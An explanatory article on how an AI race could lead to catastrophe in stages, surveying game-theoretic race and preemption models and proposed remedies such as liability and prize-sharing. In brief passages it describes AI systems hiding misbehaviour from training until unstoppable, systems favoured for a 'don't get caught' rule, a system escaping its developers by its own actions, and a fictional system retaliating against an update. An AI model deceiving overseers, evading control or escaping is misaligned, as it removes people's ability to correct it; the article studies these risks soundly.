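# How competition to build advanced AI could lead to catastrophe in stages

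## What is a staged model of catastrophe in an AI race?

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build more capable AI systems than their rivals. A staged model of catastrophe describes how such a race could end in disaster through steps that each make a later step more likely. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of a society or a lasting loss of human control over events, though some writers reserve the word for human extinction or the end of civilisation.

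In a hypothetical case, one company has the most capable AI model, and its two closest rivals are each about four months behind. The company already uses the model internally to write software and run experiments. An intruder copies the model, and within weeks a group unknown to the company is running it on rented computers with the safeguards removed. The company cannot switch it off. The rivals hear of the theft and no longer know who is ahead. One of them sells its newest system to an electricity operator after two weeks of testing instead of the planned ten. The leading company, not wanting to look slow, deploys its own system to defend a government's networks. Several powerful systems, including the stolen one, are now probing and blocking each other faster than their owners can follow. One system misclassifies a routine software update as an attack and retaliates. The power goes out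 in three countries before anyone works out who started the conflict.

### The terms

The company in the story is the leading developer, or leader, meaning the company or state project with the most capable AI systems at a given time. Its lead is the time its closest rival would need to match its present systems, which in the story is four months. A lead can shrink without any mistake in the leader's research. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), mentions operations less ambitious than stealing the model that could still eliminate much of a developer's lead.

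The intruder copied the model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, who single out the weights as especially important to protect for this reason. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight.

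Deployment means putting a system to real use, either internally by the developer's own staff or externally by customers or governments. Outsiders see only external deployment. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic study of whether rival firms can keep to a slower pace, includes a delay before a firm's internal capabilities become visible. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes abandoning the slower pace more attractive.

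A system is misaligned when it has goals or habits that differ from what its developer intended. The system that retaliated in the story may have been misaligned or merely mistaken, and its owners would have had trouble telling which.

### The stages

The sequence has three stages, and in each one the leader faces pressure to deploy early. Formal race models, such as the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), are meant to explain where that pressure comes from.

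Uncontrolled distribution is the spread of a model or its abilities to actors whom the developer cannot supervise or cut off. It can happen through theft, through publishing the weights, which is legal, or through distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one so that it picks up some of the same abilities. Each route increases the number of people who can misuse the model and weakens the developer's power to stop them. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of a 2026 scientific assessment, notes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the model is open-weight.

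Premature application is the use of a system for consequential work before there is good evidence that it is safe for that work. A model may be ready to draft letters but nowhere near ready to run a power grid, so whether a release is premature depends on how the system is used. Once an operator depends on the system, withdrawing it is difficult, and faults that a longer trial would have caught appear during real use.

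A contest among AI systems is conflict, competition or bargaining between powerful AI systems, whether they serve people or pursue their own goals. It need not be violent. For example, two systems trading in the same market are in a contest that usually hurts nobody. The danger grows as the systems become more powerful and respond to each other faster.

Each of these is a stage because it changes the odds of what follows. An event qualifies as a stage if catastrophe is more probable when the event happens than when it does not. Strictly, the link should also be causal. Suppose that fierce rivalry causes leaks and, independently, rash deployments. The two would then tend to occur together, but preventing every leak would not reduce the rash deployments.

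### The deployment problem

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called the leader's predicament the deployment problem. A developer close to building extremely powerful AI cannot be sure that its system is safe or how close the others are. If it hurries, its system may cause a disaster, but if it waits, a less careful developer may deploy first and cause the same disaster. Karnofsky compares this to a race across a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners.

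The dilemma assumes that very powerful AI is near, that it carries a serious risk of misalignment, and that this risk is hard to measure. Karnofsky argues that it is hard to measure because training a system not to misbehave may only teach it to hide the misbehaviour until nobody can stop it. The dilemma depends heavily on this last premise, because with a test that everyone trusted, a cautious developer could show its rivals where the dangers were, and most of them would presumably avoid them.

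In Karnofsky's worked example, a fictional company has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. It can use the time to make its systems safe, and then use them to do safety research, find security holes and spot dangerous AI elsewhere. Despite this long lead, Karnofsky is still worried, because even if safety added only about 10 per cent to the effort of building such a system, some of the many developers might not bother with it. He also concedes that a developer can easily persuade itself that its own systems are the safe ones. This is probably the biggest weakness of the dilemma as a guide to action, because every competitor can read the dilemma as a reason to go first.

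### Who competes with whom

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses three rivalries that are each called an "AI race". One is between companies, which compete for customers and investment. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a race was starting and that the company would move fast. Within weeks, the search engine's chatbot had threatened users. This is consistent with the idea that competition shortens testing, although a longer trial might also have missed the fault.

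When states compete for security, the stakes can make enormous risks look reasonable. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of human extinction if they hand more control to AI, and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they do not. If handing over control removed the risk of defeat, the gamble would be worth taking for anyone who thought defeat more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. But the risk of defeat would remain if the enemy, facing the same odds, also handed over control. Both sides could then face a 10 per cent chance of extinction without either gaining an advantage.

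AI systems can also compete with each other. They can come into direct conflict, as in the story, but Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a slower form of competition, natural selection, which operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions because they vary, developers build new models on successful old ones, and the useful ones spread. A system under the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one under the rule "don't get caught", so the second may win more business. This can happen even if no AI system wants anything, but only if buyers and developers reward results without looking hard at how a system got them. Buyers and developers have some control over that, though Hendrycks and colleagues think competition leaves them very little.

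The distinction matters because companies can sign agreements, if competition authorities allow it, and states can sign treaties, but it is much less clear who would sign on behalf of a population of AI systems. The rivalries also intensify each other, since companies sell to states and both deploy AI systems.

### Four ways of dividing the risk

Other writers have cut up the same territory differently. Two of the schemes sort dangers by time and two by cause.

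Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) give the most detailed timetable in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks; young AI, which is around or slightly above human level and still vulnerable; and mature AI, which has taken over the Earth. They then divide the risks at each level by who causes them: people who blunder, people who want to do harm, people who accept a risk for gain, the AI itself, or several parties whose actions combine badly. The resulting table includes a wrong command to a robot army and a cold war between two AIs. It also lists premature application, as "early adoption of untested AI solutions", among the risks that people take "rationally". They put "rationally" in quotation marks because such people ignore how many others are taking the same risk.

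This scheme shows, as the others mostly do not, that different catastrophes dominate at different levels of AI power. Narrow AI could do terrible damage, and a method for controlling a superintelligence would probably not help against it. The table shows little about how a world gets from one cell to another, but the accompanying text offers one mechanism, in which the first developer to launch provokes its rivals into launching too, whether or not they are ready.

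They also estimate how close together the teams might finish. They assume that about a hundred teams are working on general AI and are evenly spaced over two years, so the typical gap between one success and the next is about seven days. This estimate depends on the guessed number of teams. With only the ten or so main players they also mention, the gap would be about 73 days. Their timeline has held up less well, because it relies on a 2017 survey that gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061, which now looks far too late.

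Stephen Clare's model is simpler and follows one system from training to widespread use. Training brings the risk of misalignment, and deployment brings the risk of misuse. Diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy and the armed forces, brings systemic risks, such as dependence on systems that nobody can oversee. Competition adds pressure at every stage, shortening testing, leaving less time to block harmful uses and gradually removing people from decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the assessment that IISD summarised, similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but no heading in its chapter on risks mentions competition between developers. Clare's model includes competition and shows which precautions apply at each stage. His stages fit theft less well, because the stolen model in the story reached strangers before its developer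 had sold it to anyone.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) work backwards from a disaster to its possible causes. They worry about "prepotent" AI, meaning technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and that people could not stop even if they all agreed to. They call such a system misaligned if humanity could not survive the transformation, which is a much narrower meaning than the usual one. They then describe five ways such a system could come to be deployed. It could emerge from the work of several teams, with no single team having built it. One team could build it without realizing how powerful it was, or without realizing that it was misaligned. It could get out against the team's wishes, through an accident, a theft or its own actions. Or the team could release it knowingly.

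These five hazardous deployments make up Tier 1. Tier 2 consists of social conditions that make them more likely, including unsafe development races, which are listed first, and the economic displacement of people by AI. A race raises all five risks because teams divert effort from safety and miss warning signs, security is hard to build in a hurry, and a military or terrorist group might launch a dangerous system in desperation. Separating the tiers clearly shows how a race can be dangerous even though racing itself injures nobody.

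Critch and Krueger also give the best reason to expect a contest at all. If one developer builds a powerful system that follows instructions, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can make money by selling copies, and other research groups will try to reproduce it. Critch and Krueger therefore expect one system to soon become many, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. The argument rests on incentives and has no data behind it, but the incentives are ordinary. The scheme's limits are that it deals only with human extinction and that it treats a race as a constant condition, so it cannot describe a lead that disappears over four months.

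The remaining scheme, from Hendrycks and colleagues, treats the race as one of four sources of risk: malicious use (an intentional cause), the AI race (structural), organisational failure (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the system). Separating the causes helps anyone looking for remedies, since legal liability, treaties, a better safety culture and technical research address different ones. The scheme also accounts for carelessness without competition, as when a badly run company with no rival leaks a model. Hendrycks and colleagues do connect some of the sources in an example where a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it. This is close to the opening of the staged sequence, but they present it as a hypothetical, without evidence of how often it would happen.

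### The standing of the sequence

The three-stage sequence is a way of organising threats, not an established law. Nobody has observed the whole sequence, and written scenarios that describe something like it are stories. Clare does not expect the risks in his model to arrive in order, and Turchin and Denkenberger allow that some steps may be skipped.

A staged model also calls for caution because each added step makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. If each of three steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the full sequence has a one in eight chance of happening. But catastrophe could also come about in other ways, since a leak could set off a contest without a premature application in between, or a leader could cause a disaster with a system it kept in-house. The chance of a catastrophe in an AI race is therefore higher than the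 chance of this particular sequence, and blocking one stage may leave other routes open.

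## Why would developers cut safety when rivals are close?

At every stage of the sequence, a leader is under pressure to hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a short mathematical model to explain where that pressure comes from. They imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI and asked how much safety each would give up if it pursued only its own interest. Several later models build on this one by changing one assumption at a time.

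### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build AI first. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, which is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a team that wins with s = 0.8 has a one in five chance of ruining everyone, including itself.

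Armstrong and colleagues model a team that values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 10, differences in skill usually outweigh that point. If µ is 0.5, the least skilled team can overtake the most skilled by giving up a little more than half its precautions.

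Armstrong and colleagues predict what the teams will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody. The teams might all prefer that everyone be more careful, but a team that became more careful alone would fall behind. They might reach an equilibrium gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others until none would gain by cutting further.

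### How much safety the teams choose

The answer depends on what the teams know. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. All n teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n.

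Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own working AI to a rival's by e. The benefit is therefore εse/µ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the races that the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

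s = µ/(en)

as long as µ is below en. If µ is en or more, every team chooses complete safety.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, a strong team can afford precautions because it is probably ahead. A weak team seldom wins, so it has less to lose by cutting them. In equilibrium safety is proportional to capability,

s = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1, and the most capable team always wins.

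When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Call the top team's lead Δ (delta), measured here in points of capability and not in months. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking stops being attractive once es is no larger than Δ, so the leader can take precautions up to

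s = Δ/e

The model's basic reason for cutting safety when a rival is close is that more precautions would tempt the rival to overtake. The leader chooses the highest safety level, up to a maximum of 1, that avoids this. It is completely safe if its lead is at least e and takes no precautions if it has no lead.

### A worked case

Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability µ is 1.5, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. With no information, both teams choose a safety level of s = 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. With private information, each team chooses s = x/2, where x is its own capability. The better of the two teams has an average capability of 1, two-thirds of the maximum, so the winner's average safety is 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. With public information, the winner's safety equals its lead, up to 1. The average lead is 0.5, but leads above 1 add no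 further safety, so the risk is slightly above 50 per cent.

Halving the enmity changes all three results.

| What the teams know | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 33.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 51.9% | 29.6% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that true information does harm when it becomes known. At e = 1, a team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions heavily. Weak teams cut more than strong ones, which brings the scores closer together. When each team's safety level is half its capability (s = x/2), the scores span a range of only 0.75, half that of the capabilities, so cutting safety by a given amount is twice as effective at overtaking a rival. Strong teams therefore cut too. The safety level of a team of average capability falls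 from 0.75 to 0.375, and only a team at the very top of the range stays at 0.75.

The order of the other two rows flips because they involve different dangers. When capabilities are private, the danger is that a weak team wins, but when they are public, it is that the second team is close behind, however skilled both teams are. Enmity (e) matters more in the public case. Halving e there doubles the safety a leader can maintain at any given lead, up to a maximum of 1, and raises the share of races with a completely safe winner from one in nine to four in nine. With private information, the same change raises each team's safety by only a third. At µ = 1.5, the public and private cases are equally risky when e is about 0.85.

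Openness is not always better among moderately friendly rivals. If e stays at 0.5 but µ rises to 2, the private risk is 19 per cent and the public risk 23 per cent. As skill becomes more important, the teams are rarely all weak, but two strong teams can still be close together. Choosing between secrecy and openness based on this model would require values for µ and e, and there is no obvious way to measure either for real AI companies.

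### More teams, and what might help

Extra teams usually raise the risk. They always do so when teams have no information or public information. With no information, maximum enmity and µ = 1.5, for example, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 25 to 70 per cent. With private information, extra teams can lower the risk, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 33 to 58 per cent when µ is 1.5, but lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent when µ is 4.

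In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms, using a different model. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. They also find that once the market is large enough, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

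Armstrong and colleagues suggest several remedies. Funders could favour technical approaches in which recklessness gains little, which amounts to raising µ. Teams could merge, or lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. With no information, only the product of enmity and the number of teams matters, so halving either does the same good. Keeping capabilities secret would help in some conditions, but it also makes trust harder to build. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to consider another remedy, in which developers commit in advance to donating a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Winning is then worth less to a developer, so it has less reason to cut safety.

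### When luck helps decide the winner

In the 2013 model the highest score wins even if the margin is minute. Real research is less predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of the rules but let the weaker of two states sometimes win. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

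exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The parameter m is called decisiveness. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins half the time if m is 0, 73 per cent of the time if m is 2, and 99 per cent if m is 10. The original race is the case where m is infinite.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners does more to help a state win them. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether the information hazard appears. In simulations with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge only when m was above about 6, and safer below that. Two states that know they are close have less reason to drop their last precautions if luck may decide the race anyway, so they restore safety quickly as m falls. Safety recovers more slowly when capabilities are secret. Knowing nothing about capabilities was at least as safe as private knowledge at every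 value of m.

So publicity is worse than secrecy mainly in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an old one, and low decisiveness when researchers still have to search for an approach that works. An AI company that expects a larger version of its last model to be better is probably in a more decisive race than one waiting for an unknown breakthrough.

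They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk and the US government was spending heavily. In 1945 it went ahead with the first test, although some of its scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Uncertainty about the rival also mattered. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

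Information about a rival's progress can calm a race or speed it up, as two Cold War cases illustrate. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate public figures might have calmed the race. The public launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the space race was close, which led President Eisenhower to speed up a programme to which he had given low priority. Both cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the cases are better evidence of haste than of how much safety anyone gave up.

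### Leaders and followers who learn

The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes the option of waiting, which single-move models of a race leave out. It models two states, each at one of three levels of knowledge. In every period, a state can wait, with some chance of moving up a level, or deploy the technology. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. Below the top level, deployment may bring victory, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hurts both states, while at the top level there is no risk of disaster.

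In this model, a close race is sometimes safer. A follower at the lowest level can deploy only a crude version it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. So when enmity is high and the crude version has a decent chance of working, the follower risks deploying it while behind, and the risk of disaster falls once it catches up. When enmity is moderate, or the crude version is nearly useless, the follower waits, and the risk rises as it catches up. Higher enmity never reduces the risk in any version of the model.

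This considerably qualifies the 2013 result, in which a larger lead always lets the leader be safer and the follower's recklessness does no damage because the follower never wins. Here, the follower can win or cause the disaster itself, and the leader may deploy early to end the race before either happens.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make the race more dangerous. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states hold back their most powerful versions before catching up if deploying them carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy them straight away. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would make each deployment safer but increase the overall risk, because both states would then deploy. Further reductions below 17 per cent do lower the overall risk. The example probably understates the danger, since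 Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

### Short races and long ones

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues ask how the length of a race changes behaviour. In their model, developers compete over many rounds, with a small income in each and a large prize at the end. Careful developers pay for precautions. Reckless ones skip them and move v times as fast, but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out all their earnings. Han and colleagues simulate a population in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, rather than solving for a Nash equilibrium.

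In a short race the prize outweighs everything else. Two careful developers share it. Two reckless ones get it v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Caution is therefore better for both when (1 − p)v is below 1, or in other words when

p > 1 − 1/v.

But a careful developer that meets a reckless one loses the whole prize. Because of this, caution spreads through the population only when

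p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If recklessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, developers gradually become reckless when the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent, even though they would all be better off being careful. Below 33 per cent, recklessness benefits them individually and collectively, and above 78 per cent, fear of a setback is enough to keep them careful. With more than two teams, the middle range, where rules are needed, grows and the range where fear is enough disappears, because a single reckless team can take the prize from all the careful ones.

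In a long race the income from each round outweighs the distant prize, and careful developers usually prevail because they have earnings to protect. When the risk is low, they can even be more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that encouraging risk might then raise welfare, meaning the average benefit to the developers. That measure leaves out people outside the race, so the conclusion is a poor guide to risks that could kill them. The more useful lesson is that developers may behave differently depending on how close they think the finish is. Han and colleagues add that talk about how near AGI is could affect the race.

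In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a similar game. In each round, they chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices raised a participant's private risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no difference between 60 and 90 per cent. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

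The rival's last move predicted unsafe choices in an analysis of 338 participants that the researchers had not planned in advance. In the fuller statistical models, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by some 80 to 90 per cent. People who were behind also tended to take more risks than people who were ahead, though this result was weaker and depended on which factors the analysis included. The experiment supports the idea that people match each other's recklessness. It is weak evidence of how a company would act if the setback could hurt everyone, because each participant risked only their own winnings.

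### How much depends on the assumptions

The 2013 model has a single winner, so a team that comes second loses a great deal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead models two firms that earn profits continuously, with no final prize. A disaster would end those profits for both, and the danger grows as the more advanced firm moves further beyond what current safety work can handle. The firms race when that danger is low, but once it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they can hold each other to a slower pace. A large shared risk can restrain rivals in this setting because a firm that slows down still has profits to protect.

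In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that information can help with this kind of restraint. They consider firms that would each stop if the other did. If a firm takes too long to notice that its rival has stopped, neither has a good reason to go first, and both may race until disaster strikes. Fast enough detection solves this problem. But at middling levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better, since a firm that expects to notice quickly may prefer to let its rival stop first. Knowing what a rival is doing is different from knowing how capable it is, and a transparency policy could reveal either or both.

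Another weakness of the original model is that it counts only the winner's safety. With public information, the second team's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, so at maximum enmity it takes no precautions. This does no harm in the model because the second team loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues count the loser's precautions as well, since they would matter if both sides tested dangerous systems along the way. Each side then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. In the earlier case of two teams with no information, µ = 1.5 and maximum enmity, giving both sides equal weight halves their safety from 0.75 to 0.375 and raises the risk from 25 to 62.5 per cent.

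*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also allows for a disaster starting at any company. In its main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit on the share of computing power used for research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs taken from another group's illustrative scenario, so the comparison shows the direction of the effect better than its size. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

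Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its research findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. This is consistent with the information hazard, which arises when rivals learn how capable a company is without getting the discoveries that would let them catch up. But publication also helps people outside the race, including foreign rivals, so it could make uncontrolled distribution more likely even as it relieves the pressure on the leader.

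The remaining assumption is that safety always slows development, an effect that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls an "alignment tax". In the 2013 model, each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit. This is too simple, because some precautions barely reduce performance and others benefit the developer. An AI system that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell, so even a reckless company would want one. The models apply better to precautions that mostly cause delay, such as another two months of testing before a release. Putting more resources into safety does not fully replace that time. In Gan's scenario, making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75 per cent to about 54 per cent.

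## When would a leader deploy too early?

In a preemption game, a developer chooses when to deploy its system, whereas in most of the race models so far it chooses how careful to be. Waiting makes the system safer, but the first developer to deploy takes most of the prize, which might be customers or a decisive advantage (superiority large enough to dominate every rival).

Suppose two equally capable developers both plan to deploy in December. Either could take most of the prize by deploying in November, which gives the other a reason to deploy in October. The date keeps moving earlier until the system would be so poor that deploying it first is worth no more than coming second with a finished one. Both developers might prefer to wait until December, but neither can trust the other to do so.

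In a preliminary paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) works through an example with two firms. A system's quality rises from 0 towards 1 with development time t, following the formula 1 − e^(−t), and its harm falls as quality rises. The first firm to release gets 70 per cent of the market and the second gets 30 per cent. Both firms discount later profits at a rate of 10 per cent per unit of time. A firm with no rival would release at t = 2.40, when quality has reached 0.91. Competition brings the first release forward to t = 0.38, when quality is only 0.32. Releasing first at that point earns exactly as much as releasing second at t = 2.40.

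A leader deploys too early if it deploys before a social planner would. Economists use this term for an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. In Qi's example, the leader deploys at 0.38, but the planner would wait until 2.64. Competition explains most of this gap, because a firm with no rival would wait until 2.40 even though it also ignores the harm its systems do to other people. Ignoring that harm explains the rest. If the planner gave harm ten times the weight, it would wait until about 3.29, and ignoring harm would explain almost a third of the gap.

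### A disaster that drops out of the choice

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), the finance researcher David Tan disputes the expectation that a developer would take more care if it would itself suffer in the disaster.

The idea is easiest to see with simple payoffs. A developer has a system ready, and its rival is about to deploy one that is equally safe. Let p be the chance that a deployed system works safely, V the value of winning, S the value of coming second, and D the cost of a disaster to each side. Deploying gives

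pV − (1 − p)D

and letting the rival deploy gives

pS − (1 − p)D.

The disaster term is the same whichever side deploys, so going first is better by p(V − S) however large D is. If p is 0.5, V is 100, S is 0 and D is 1,000, deploying gives −450 and letting the rival deploy gives −500. If D is a million, both choices are terrible, but deploying is still better by 50. Both sides would be better off if nobody deployed, which gives each of them zero, but neither can ensure that alone.

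Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In the full model, two states compete to deploy AGI. The chance that it is safe grows with the time τ (tau) they spend on safety research, following p = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ (lambda) is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 per year, p is 39 per cent after one year and 92 per cent after five. The first state to deploy pays a cost I and gets most of the value V, while the second gets a share f. If there is a failure, each state loses D. V drifts randomly over time, but this does not affect the results, because they come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment.

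A state prefers going first to coming second once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2f)p),

which does not contain D. But deploying is better for that state than a world in which nobody deploys only once V exceeds

(I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − f)p).

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where states deploy even though they expect it to leave them worse off. A planner who counts both states' losses would wait until V exceeds (I + 2(1 − p)D)/p. The thresholds below assume that the winner takes everything (f = 0), p = 0.8 and I = 20.

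| V must exceed this before | D = 300 | D = 600 |
|---|---|---|
| a state prefers going first to coming second | 25 | 25 |
| the state that deploys expects to gain | 100 | 175 |
| the two states together expect to gain | 175 | 325 |

If V is 60 and D is 300, for example, deploying gives −32 and coming second gives −60, so a state deploys. Doubling D leaves the first threshold unchanged and raises the other two, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region without delaying deployment. When the winner takes everything, the region exists for any D above zero unless the system is certain to be safe.

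Tan's planner counts only the two competing states. A planner who also counted everyone else would wait even longer if those people would lose more from a failure than they would gain from a success.

American and Chinese AI research accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction, which Tan regards as consistent with the model. It is, but governments that thought the experts were wrong would have accelerated their research too. The model explains how a race could continue among people who take the danger seriously, but it isn't evidence that today's competitors do.

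### Closing the suicide region

Both sides bear the damage D from a catastrophe, so it cancels out of the decision to go first. One of Tan's remedies is therefore to impose a cost only on the side that deploys. If that side owes a liability K when its system fails, the threshold for going first in a winner-takes-all race becomes (I + (1 − p)K)/p. This equals the planner's threshold when K is 2D, or 600 in the example with D = 300. Tan concedes that nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and thinks the rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive. A smaller liability would still narrow the region where a leader deploys too early.

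Nobody could collect a penalty after an extinction, so Tan proposes that a developer hand over capital in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The penalty in the formula is due only if the system fails. One that is due either way could be smaller, at 2(1 − p)D, which is 120 in the example instead of 600. That makes the remedy look more practical than it does under the 2D rule, though a state that expected to dominate the world might pay and deploy anyway.

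The other remedy is to share the prize. If second place is worth as much as first, nobody gains by hurrying. The share that raises the threshold to the planner's level is

f = (1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D),

which is 43 per cent in the example and approaches a half as D grows. Tan suggests windfall clauses as a way of sharing. The difficulty is that the winner has to keep its promise, and in this model the winner is strong enough to ignore everyone else.

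Verification, which lets rivals check each other's progress, helps early in the race. A leader that can see its closest rival is a year behind can slow down to do safety work and still stay ahead. If six months of work would raise p from 0.8 to 0.9, the leader could do that work and still deploy first. It would be better off whatever the size of D, as long as the delay had few other downsides. Near the end of the race, the same information is dangerous, because a state that sees its rival about to deploy, and expects to lose everything, may rush out an unfinished system first. Tan calls this breakout instability and recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that a state that is behind has less to fear from waiting.

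Tan also argues that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that persuades everyone that D is large, would not slow the race unless it led to remedies like these. This seems too strong, because a warning shot might also persuade states that their systems are less safe than they had thought, and p does not cancel out. In the example, if their estimate of p fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the threshold for going first would rise from 25 to 67, and a state facing a V of 60 would no longer want to go first.

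### When the size of the disaster matters

The cancellation depends on the risk being the same whoever deploys. Suppose, in an example that is not from Tan's paper, that V is 100, S is 0, and a developer's own system has a 0.8 chance of working safely while its rival's has a 0.9 chance. Deploying gives 80 − 0.2D, and letting the rival deploy gives −0.1D, so waiting is better once D exceeds 800, or eight times the value of winning. This is not an extreme figure if the disaster is human extinction. But the threshold rises quickly as the two systems' chances of working safely get closer. If the developer's own chance is 0.89, D has to exceed 8,900.

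But Karnofsky conceded that developers easily persuade themselves that their own systems are the safe ones. D then re-enters the calculation with the opposite sign, so a larger disaster makes deploying more attractive. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. If a developer puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8, and deployment costs 20, then once D exceeds 200 it would deploy even a worthless system to stop the rival from going first. The developers who worry most about a disaster may therefore be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

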